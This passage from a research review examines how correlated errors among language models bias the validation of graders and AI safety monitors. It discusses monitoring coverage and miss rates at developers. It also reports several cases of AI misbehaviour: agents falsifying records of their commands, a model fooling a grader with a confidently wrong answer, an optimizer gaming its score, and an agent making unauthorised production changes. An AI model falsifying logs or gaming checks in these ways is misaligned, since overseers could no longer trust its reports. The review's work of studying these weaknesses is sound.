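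*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), a smaller study, had found the same pattern a year earlier. Bradley compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the difficult multiple-choice test used for the Hugging Face figures, and calculated how many standard deviations each pair's number of matching wrong answers was above the number expected by chance. The lowest result was 2.97 and the median was 13.15.

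Random slips don't seem to explain this. Bradley also asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the options and withholding the passage each question referred to. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

### Similarity and capability

Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) as a single measure that covers all questions, treats different wrong answers as a disagreement and doesn't rise merely because both models are accurate. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, not only its final choice.

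The calculation starts with observed agreement. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then averages the result over all questions:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. The next step is to work out how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probability that each model puts on the correct option, and let k be the number of options. An independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so

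c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

The last step is the same as for Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each put 70% probability on the correct answer in a test with four options. If the models were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and make the same mistake on 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they agree on 64% instead, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.25. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. For firm yes-or-no answers from two equally accurate models, CAPA equals the error correlation ρ.

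Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the reasoning tasks, though the individual tasks had at most 250 questions and gave noisier results. The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions), which the researchers suggest may be because developers used similar instruction data.

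Some of the rise may come from stronger models guessing less. The weakest models on the list, such as the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, probably answered many questions almost at random, and random answers from two models match only by chance. The strongest, such as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, date from late 2024, and the newest models in Kim and colleagues' work are about the same age. Both papers therefore describe models much less capable than current ones.

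Two models can share fewer errors in total even as their errors become more correlated, because better models make fewer errors. If both models have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, each repeats a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the other's errors. With a 30% error rate and a correlation of 0.2, each model repeats 44% of the other's errors, and both are wrong on 13.2% of cases. With a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.5, they share errors on only 5.5% of cases, but each repeats 55% of the other's errors. Once that share passes one half, an agreement score overstates accuracy instead of understating it.

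### Newer models and the effect of family

Measurements from 2026 cover newer models, though usually far fewer of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models as graders on RewardBench, where a grader picks the better of two answers and the right choice is known. The graders were right 89% of the time on average. Errors of graders from different providers had a mean correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier grader and an open-weight one. The paper suggests that similarly capable frontier graders share more errors, but its experiment could not identify the cause.

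If a developer used one frontier grader to validate another, with an 11% error rate and an error correlation of 0.42, the formula above implies that each grader would repeat about 48% of the other's errors. On average, the agreement score would then be close to the true accuracy. The same graders did worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety research dataset, averaging 68% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.41. There, each would repeat about 60% of the other's errors, and a grader with 68% accuracy would appear to have about 74%. Some of those errors may reflect doubtful labels, since safety judgments are less clear-cut than arithmetic.

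In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models from nine providers, all current in June 2026, within and across families. Gorbett and colleagues made the same comparison with 15 open-weight models. They trained two kinds of probe to read from a model's internal state whether it treats a claim as true.

| Measurement | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
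|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, RewardBench | 0.40 (Gemini only) | 0.42 |

Choosing a model from another family usually lowers the correlation slightly, and has even less effect on the number of shared errors. With one kind of probe, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the other kind, pairs from the same family accepted fewer, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Gorbett and colleagues explain that the correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the models' own error rates account for the rest. A reduction in correlation of the size they observed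 lowers the rate of shared errors by about one percentage point, which a slightly less accurate second model can easily cancel out.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for repeated answers from the same model. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

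*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher average error correlation, 0.77, between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in a crowd, a range from work published in 2014. The 0.77 is weak evidence of a common flaw, because a forecast's error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who both sensibly give each of a hundred coin tosses a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors.

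### Questions that every model fails

Even when a developer has many models, all of them can be wrong about the same case. Chen measured how often this happens in an expanded pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model failed on 16.4%, so for almost a third of its errors, none of the other 66 models had the right answer. If the models' wrong answers differed, comparing them would still have revealed an error, but it could not have supplied the correct answer.

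Any method that selects one of the models' own answers, such as a vote or a system that sends each question to the most suitable model, will be wrong whenever all the models are wrong. The rate at which this happens limits the method's accuracy, which could not exceed 94.8% on MATH-500.

Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs, which Chen argues hides the failures that all models share. If every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and each also fails independently on 20% of the rest, the error correlation between any two models is only 0.17. Two models both fail on 8.8% of questions and ten models all fail on 5.0%, but adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%.

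Chen used a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model of how several events depend on one another, to predict the rate of universal failure on MATH-500 from the pairwise correlations. The predicted rate was 2.1% using the average correlation and 2.3% using all the individual correlations. The observed rate was more than twice as high. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models, but the gap widened as Chen added models. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 universal failures. The 90% interval for the ratio of the observed rate to the 2.1% prediction is 1.7 to 3.4.

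No better formula could fix this, because pairwise figures don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. If all three are independent, they all fail on 12.5% of questions. But the pairwise figures would be the same if all three failed on 25% of questions and exactly one failed on the rest, or if exactly two failed on 75% of questions and none failed on the rest.

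Answer format greatly affects how often all models miss the same question. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and found none that every model missed. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for free-form answers. Every model failed the same 10 questions (12.7%), although the scientific content had not changed. On competitive programming problems, which are also open-ended, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63.

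Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed blindly among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, so a multiple-choice test can hide a question that no model knows how to answer. The free-form result has its own weakness because a panel of five language models graded the answers. If the graders made the same mistake on a question, they could have rejected correct answers and made it look as though every model had failed.

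Although a monitor's verdict has only two options, finding misbehaviour in a transcript is probably more like an open-ended problem than a multiple-choice test, in that all the models can easily fail together. A monitor that detects nothing wrong normally reports that the transcript is harmless rather than guessing, so monitors that miss the same misbehaviour usually give the same wrong verdict. Similarly, the fourteen models in *Beyond Consensus* often all missed the same invalid label.

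When every model misses a question, the answer key may also be wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Bradley found 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong. Blind guessing would explain few of these, since 37 models guessing among ten options would all miss a given question only about 2% of the time. The models did not generally agree on one wrong answer. The share choosing the most common one ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%, depending on the question.

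At least 36 of the 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer on seven questions, the top of that range. In six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct, so near-unanimous agreement against the key mostly meant that the models were right. Such questions were rare, and Bradley notes that the key was usually correct. In the paper on numerical estimates, a check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key were not the main source of the shared error.

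### The objection from item difficulty

Kim, Goel and their colleagues used chance rates that assume every question is equally hard for a given model. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that this assumption can make errors appear shared. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will often fail together, even if nothing else connects them. Kim and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation, and Nikhil Garg is an author of both their paper and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*.

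To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ, and gives each question a number d for how easy it is and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that a model answers correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

where Φ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated these numbers from the models' results, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result and calculated the correlation between what was left over for each pair of models. A positive correlation means that the two models agree more than their abilities and the questions' difficulty would predict.

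Their first experiment used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. Most pairs of models showed clear excess agreement under Kim's baseline, Goel's baseline and an item response model that held difficulty constant. When the item response model let difficulty vary, the excess shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results changed little whether they treated each answer option or each question as an item.

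That result seems to suggest that models on HELM make largely independent errors, but it relies on estimates of question difficulty based only on how many models got each question wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard.

In the second experiment, Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the full item response model and changing which AI models they included. With only OpenAI's models from HELM, the excess correlation was little more than noise, although these models presumably share much of their design and training. Correlation appeared among them when the researchers added models from other companies. The same pattern held for simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty random forests, one type of such program, seemed unrelated until the researchers added other types. Without models that succeed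 where a group fails, researchers can't distinguish questions that are hard for that group from questions that are hard for everyone.

The two readings of HELM therefore predict the same data. The models may be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that the estimated difficulties have absorbed their shared errors. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which is correct. They prove that any pattern of joint errors can be rewritten as independent errors with enough hidden characteristics of the questions, so a more elaborate statistical model wouldn't resolve this. When they increased the number of ability dimensions to 64, the remaining correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero. An analyst has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement count as expected.

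Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models, which come from a wider range of contributors, share some error structure that question difficulty does not explain. When they represented each model with two abilities instead of one, the models formed two clusters. Strength in particular subjects did not explain the clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had made the models and which base models they had used.

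Other attempts to separate the two causes give mixed results. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a briefing on the website Future Shock, analysed 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but after an adjustment for difficulty the median leftover correlation was −0.018. The same models supplied the difficulty estimates, which is the weakness Jo and colleagues identified, and only about 4% of possible pairs had enough results in common to compare. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions, a small positive dependence between families remained (0.068, with an interval of 0.039 to 0.093).

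Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if they lacked the same piece of knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters. This preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali controlled for guessing, only a marginal excess remained. This suggests that some of the shared structure on multiple-choice tests comes from the format rather than from knowledge.

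Goel and colleagues found evidence against difficulty as the whole explanation. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that similarity was about equal at every level, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty did not explain why similarity rises with capability, but unlike Jo and colleagues, they did not estimate a separate difficulty for each question.

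Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. To estimate how much structure two models' replies had in common, they measured how well a compression program could shorten the replies when it processed them together. They then compared how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks with the rate expected by chance. Because nearly every model chooses certain wrong answers, they based the chance rate on how often the other 36 models chose the same ones. Pairs whose writing differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with a modest average correlation of −0.22 after controls for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. Question difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a question is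 equally hard whichever two models one compares.

### Difficulty in a validation set

The cause of a shared error does not affect the monitor's validation score. If the monitor and the reference model both miss a harmful transcript, the monitor is scored as correct, whether they missed it because it is subtle or because both learned the same false belief in training. The bias in the score depends only on how the two models' errors are correlated among cases with the same true verdict.

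Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, which is blatant in 900 and subtle in 100. A monitor and its reference model each miss 1% of the blatant cases and 80% of the subtle ones, and their misses are independent within each group. Each model misses 89 transcripts, including 64 that both miss. If neither raises false alarms, the reference model flags 911 transcripts and the monitor flags 886 of those. Measured against the reference model, the monitor's sensitivity is therefore 97.3%, while its true sensitivity is 91.1%. An analyst who knew which transcripts were subtle would find no excess correlation, but the bias depends on the error correlation across all the transcripts, which is 0.69. So even if difficulty explained all the excess agreement on benchmarks, agreement with a reference model would be no safer as a measure of accuracy.

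The best remedy depends on the cause of the shared misses. If the cases are simply hard, a third model of the same ability from another family would catch only about 13 of the 64, and the developer would do better with a more capable reference model or more information about each case. If common training is responsible, a model with different training might catch most of them even if it were no more accurate overall.

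When two models make the same mistakes because the cases are hard, they also tend to disagree on some similar cases, which can help a reviewer find the shared mistakes. In the example, the two models disagree on about 50 transcripts, and 32 of those are among the 100 subtle ones. A person reviewing the disagreements could notice what they have in common and then read similar transcripts on which the models agreed, which include the 64 shared misses. If a shared false belief instead led both models to the same verdict every time, there might be no disagreements on that kind of case to review.

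"Difficult" in these analyses means difficult for the models in the sample. Item response theory would assign the same high difficulty to a transcript that any reader would mislabel and to one that only language models would mislabel. The developer would need to treat the two very differently, since a person could quickly label the second kind correctly.

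## Studies of graders and monitors scored against model-made labels

Unlike benchmarks, real agent transcripts usually have no answer key, so studies of monitors often rely on labels made by other models. Apollo Research's July 2026 comparison of monitors, a fairly careful example, covered 16 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and 2,904 transcripts of coding agents. Each model read a whole transcript and scored the severity of one kind of failure, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, on a scale from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

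### How Apollo made its labels

Apollo took real coding sessions and had a model insert a failure of an intended severity into each one. A filter then dropped transcripts that didn't look plausible. An inserted failure could turn out more or less serious than intended, so Apollo used several models, in stages of scoring, review and correction, to set each transcript's reference score. These models were given the details of the inserted failure, while the monitors under test were told only which kind of failure to look for.

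A reference model given information about the failure is unlikely to miss it entirely, even when a monitor does. But it still has to rate how serious the failure is, and the extra information helps less with that. In one transcript, the agent's task was to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production pipeline and made changes to production data that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8, and Apollo thought either 7 or 8 was justifiable. GPT-5.5 gave the transcript 7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it 5, and Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2.

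Apollo adjusted the pipeline until its scores matched the researchers' own judgment in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. If those 100 were a fresh random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels would run from almost zero to 5.4%, or about 158 of the 2,904 transcripts. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Apollo kept adjusting until it reached this result. A pipeline that mislabelled 5% of cases would have about a 4% chance of getting at least 99 of 100 right in one random sample, but a 31% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

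Errors that a monitor shares with the pipeline may also be concentrated in particular kinds of transcript, and a sample of 100 contains few of each kind. If the pipeline misjudges one kind of case that makes up 2% of the set, or about 58 transcripts, a random sample of 100 has a 40% chance of including at most one of them. Only 45 transcripts are at severity 10, the most serious level, and a random sample of 100 has about a one-in-five chance of including none of them.

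Apollo acknowledges that the study is circular because it rewards agreement with the pipeline, and advises readers to treat the results as relative. But a relative comparison can still favour a monitor that shares more of the reference's errors, as with Monitor B in the earlier example. Apollo ranks Claude Opus 4.8 as the best single monitor but, in describing the labels, doesn't name the models that produced them. If Claude models did much of the labelling, some of that lead could come from shared judgments.

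### What the correlations can show

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two sources order the transcripts by severity, with 1 meaning an identical order. Of the monitors, Opus 4.8 had the highest correlation with the reference scores, at 0.90, but its correlation with Sonnet 5 was 0.93. If Apollo had used Opus 4.8 as its reference, Sonnet 5 would have scored higher than any monitor did against the actual reference scores.

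If the two models differed from the reference scores independently, their correlation with each other would be roughly the product of their correlations with the reference, which is at most 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. Their actual correlation is 0.93, so they must differ from the reference in similar ways. They may share errors, or the reference may be wrong in some cases where both models are right.

Apollo also subtracted each monitor's score from the reference score and correlated these residuals between pairs of monitors. The correlation was as high as 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. A residual equals a monitor's error only where the reference is right, so these figures may differ from the correlations between the monitors' actual errors.

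Write r for the reference's error on a transcript, and a and b for the errors of two monitors. The true severity cancels out in the subtraction, so the residuals are r − a and r − b, and their covariance is

cov(r − a, r − b) = var(r) + cov(a, b) − cov(r, a) − cov(r, b)

The reference's error appears in both residuals, so they tend to be correlated even if the two monitors' errors are unrelated. If all three errors are independent and equally variable, the residuals have a correlation of 0.5. With independent errors, a correlation of 0.78 would require the reference's errors to have about 3.5 times the variance of each monitor's, which is hard to reconcile with Apollo's hand check. The Claude models therefore probably share errors, but to what extent depends on the quality of the labels. Their error correlation would be 0.78 if the labels were perfect, and 0.56 if the labels' errors were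 independent of the monitors' errors and equally variable.

The last two terms of the formula matter most for validation. When a monitor makes exactly the same error as the reference, r and a cancel and the residual is zero. Residuals measure only differences from the reference, so they can't show how many errors a monitor shares with it.

The difference between families is better evidence. Every pair of monitors is scored against the same reference, so the reference's errors can't easily explain why Claude models resemble one another and Gemini models don't. Differences in accuracy could explain part of it, because the reference's errors make up a larger share of the residuals when the monitors' own errors are smaller.

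Kim and colleagues did a similar calculation with human ratings as the reference. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves. Residuals from a typical pair of models had a correlation of 0.65, with no clear difference between pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies. The same caution applies here, because if the researchers rated a résumé too harshly, every model's residual for it would shift in the same direction.

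### Graders compared with an answer key

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues measured the bias directly by using models as graders on questions with known answers. They took the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard, used its answers as the key, and scored every other model against that key. They then compared these scores with the models' true accuracy. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. The overstatement was especially large for some models from the grader's own company.

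A short calculation explains the pattern. A model gains credit when it repeats the grader's wrong answer and loses credit when it is right and the grader is wrong. Suppose that the model fails a share w of the questions that the grader fails, and that its wrong answer matches the grader's a share m of the time. Its score is too high when mw is greater than 1 − w, which means when

w > 1 / (1 + m)

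For a typical unrelated pair on HELM, m is about 60%, so the score is too high if the model fails more than 62.5% of the questions that the grader fails. A weaker model will often exceed that threshold, while a stronger one will get many of those questions right. With yes-or-no verdicts, m is 100% and the threshold falls to the 50% derived earlier, so scores are more likely to be too high for monitors than for models taking a multiple-choice test. Kim and colleagues recommend using ground truth to correct the scores separately for each combination of grader and model.

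Their study only compared choices, so the graders never read another model's answer. Goel and colleagues tested the more usual arrangement, in which graders do read the answers. They gave 39 models the same 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice results to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each grader. Nine models then graded the free-form answers as right or wrong, relying on their own knowledge instead of an answer key.

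All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble one another and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three of the other graders. For example, Qwen2.5-72B graded the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

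The effect was larger for small graders, and all nine graders are much weaker than current models. Goel and colleagues also measured accuracy on questions with answer options, while the graders marked answers given without them, so part of the remaining correlation could come from models that do unusually well without options. Still, leaving the grader's own answers out of a leaderboard would not prevent this bias, because the grader also favours other models that make similar mistakes.

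### Graders compared with human judgments

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, whereas ordinary language models usually reason before giving a verdict. All five graded texts such as essays and chatbot replies against individual criteria, with human judgments available for all 5,003 pairs of text and criterion.

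Rao and Callison-Burch selected Jev's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of texts, and checked how the three language models had marked the same cases. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, which they estimated by counting how often each model gave that answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

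A developer who validated Jev against one of these graders would have counted nearly all of its most confident mistakes as correct. The developer would also be least likely to check those verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the uncertain ones to one of the inexpensive graders. The system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single grader, because when Jev was confident, it was seldom right where the other grader would have been wrong.

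Some of these errors may be defensible. Where several people had rated the same text, they had disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The graders were also given the researchers' versions of the marking criteria, while the human raters had the original instructions, which may have included conventions missing from the graders' versions. On a set of learners' essays, 36% of the human labels were at level 4 or 5, but Jev and the three language models gave those levels no more than about 4% of the time. Graders that misapplied the scale in the same way would agree with one another while using a different standard from the one the developer wanted. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the graders agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

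Tang and Qu (2026) used models to check a benchmark's labels and found that high agreement with people can also be misleading (*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*). A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, with only one intended to be acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. On 19 of these, no more than half chose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu call such labels unsupported. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, because dialects differ and acceptability is a matter of degree, but a check on the benchmark should find them.

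Three models chose the better sentence in each pair. Tang and Qu compared the models with human panels of various sizes, using the remaining human judges' verdicts as the standard.

| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Each of the three models | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |
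| Majority of the three models | 94.9% | 11% |

Every model scores higher than a panel of five people on agreement alone, but only 19 of the 348 labels are unsupported, so a validator that approved every label without reading the sentences would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of pairs. One person caught several times as many of the unsupported labels as a typical model did, but also raised many false alarms. These catch rates are rough because there are so few unsupported labels. The gap between person and model was much smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where the models caught 38% to 46% of unsupported labels and one person caught 50%.

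The models also rejected some labels that people supported. To look for a pattern in these rejections, Tang and Qu tested ten small open models on the English and French pairs. Their main validator was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which this time rated each sentence separately. Among pairs with supported labels, the small models were 18.9 points less accurate on those that Gemini flagged than on the rest. They were also 13.7 points less accurate on pairs that one person flagged, so some of the gap reflects sentences that are hard for both people and models. The larger gap for Gemini suggests that it also shared difficulties with the small models. Tang and Qu found a similar result when they repeated the test in Dutch.

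Deleting every pair that Gemini flagged raised the small models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so comparing them only with one another would not have shown that the benchmark had become easier for all of them.

### Graders chosen by agreement with a model

Researchers also use agreement with a stronger model to decide which graders to trust. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) studied whether chatbots leave out important warnings when they remember that a user prefers short answers. Cahyono chose two models to grade the chatbots' answers after comparing candidates with GPT-6.1 Terra on 80 items from 40 older answers. Both agreed with Terra on 91% of the items, and repeated runs gave between 88% and 95%. Cahyono notes as a limitation that the study does not report how often the graders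 agreed with people. Terra had also checked the scenarios and the points that a good answer should include, so the same model influenced both the answer key and the choice of graders.

The two graders agreed with each other on 82% of the full study's 39,195 items, which suggests that this small check may have overstated their agreement with Terra. That is the lowest rate possible if each grader agrees with Terra on 91% of yes-or-no verdicts. If both graders disagreed with Terra on any item, their average agreement with it must have been below 91%. Cahyono counted an omission only when both graders found it, which guards against one grader's mistakes but not against mistakes they share.

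Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a test set of 54 code directories, each with quality scores on a five-point scale. Senior engineers scored 15 of them. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39. A close match on the 15 directories used for tuning is weak evidence that the model's scores for the rest are accurate. Wahi acknowledges this, calling the setup "the arrangement we spend the rest of the paper arguing against", and says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

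Wahi's project also showed how choosing a grader by its agreement with reference scores can fail. An automatic optimizer rewrote a grader's instructions and kept whichever version produced scores closest to the reference. In an early prototype, it replaced the entire marking guide with placeholder text. The grader's replies no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a 3 every time. The optimizer kept this version because the constant 3s were slightly closer to the reference than the grader's earlier scores, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96.

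*Beyond the Payload* (2026), which studies whether coding agents warn users about malicious content, had two people independently label 192 transcripts and then resolve their disagreements. The grader's kappa with the final human labels was 0.83. The grader and the people each found warnings in 20 transcripts, so the overall rates matched exactly, but three of the grader's 20 were wrong and it missed three that the people had found. Its sensitivity was 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%. The interval is wide because so few of the 192 transcripts contained warnings.

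What the reviewers can see also matters. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, the main reviewer saw a label and a reason proposed by two models before checking the evidence and deciding. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, and the reviewer's decision overruled the models. But a plausible wrong reason could lead the reviewer to the same mistake, and the human check would then appear to confirm it.

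### What developers report about their monitors

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about how they monitor their internal agents after the fact. The figures it discusses don't rely on agreement with another model. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain misbehaviour, so the correct verdict is known in advance. OpenAI compares its monitor with employees' reports. GovAI considers this comparison weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

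A test with planted attacks avoids the bias from an imperfect reference model. Its main limitation is that it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour someone thought to plant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a catch rate above 80% for Anthropic's monitors. In a separate test, Anthropic found that its training monitors reliably caught about 90% of known ways of cheating on tasks. In one of the gaps, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

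These rates may not hold for the whole monitoring process. Anthropic does not report how many of its synthetic attacks reach a human reviewer, and GovAI notes that later filters can discard transcripts that a monitor has flagged. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the stages in which models summarise flagged transcripts and people review them. Anthropic also sometimes changes its filters without measuring how the changes affect the amount of misbehaviour they catch.

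The transcript itself can also cause shared errors. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran and the results they received. Charnock and colleagues report that this affected about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators reviewed. Two models that read the same false record can reach the same wrong verdict even if they have nothing else in common, and so can a person. A reference model helps only if it has other evidence of what the agent did, such as the server's logs.

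*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand they process. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is about one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

The 50 transcripts are not a random sample of the flags either. A second stage of automated filtering removes likely false alarms before AI control researchers see the results, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal site that summarises Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to the same site, only about half of the text from internal agent tools passed through the relevant monitor at some point. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded its monitoring to cover most other internal use of frontier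 agents. This should leave fewer transcripts unmonitored, but it does not measure how often the monitors are wrong.

To find misses, people would have to check a very large random sample of the transcripts that the monitors passed as harmless. Anthropic's flag rate implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If the monitors missed misbehaviour in one of every 100,000, there would be at least 500 misses a week. A reviewer would need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

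Anthropic faced this difficulty when it reviewed a past gap in its safeguards, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), an article on a personal site, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. People then audited 62 that it had flagged as high-risk and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. Like the review of OpenAI's alerts, this audit could not find misuse that the model had missed.

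## Experiments on shared training data as a source of common errors

Benchmark results show that models share errors but not how those errors arose. A grader and its reference model could come to share an error in at least five ways, and researchers have tested some of these much more thoroughly than others. In the table, "pretraining" means the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and "base model" means the model this stage produces.

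| Route to a shared error | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Both models read overlapping text in pretraining | Correlational |
| One model learns from the other's outputs | Experimental |
| Both learn from a third model's outputs | Mostly conjectural |
| Both learn from the same human feedback | Correlational |
| Both start from the same base model | Experimental for preferences, correlational for errors |

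### Pretraining text and human feedback

Most large models were probably trained on much of the same web text. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) carefully separates its graders but concedes that the two models involved, Yi-1.5 and LLaMA-3, were probably both trained on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This is plausible but unconfirmed.

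Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for consequences of shared failures among 18 models from six families. For each pair, they measured how much more often both models failed the same questions than the questions' difficulty predicted, giving more weight to easy questions. Three of the models then graded answers to a different set of questions. A grader's approvals were more likely to be mistaken when the answers came from a model with which it shared more failures. The rank correlation was 0.51 on MMLU-Pro and 0.44 on MATH-500.

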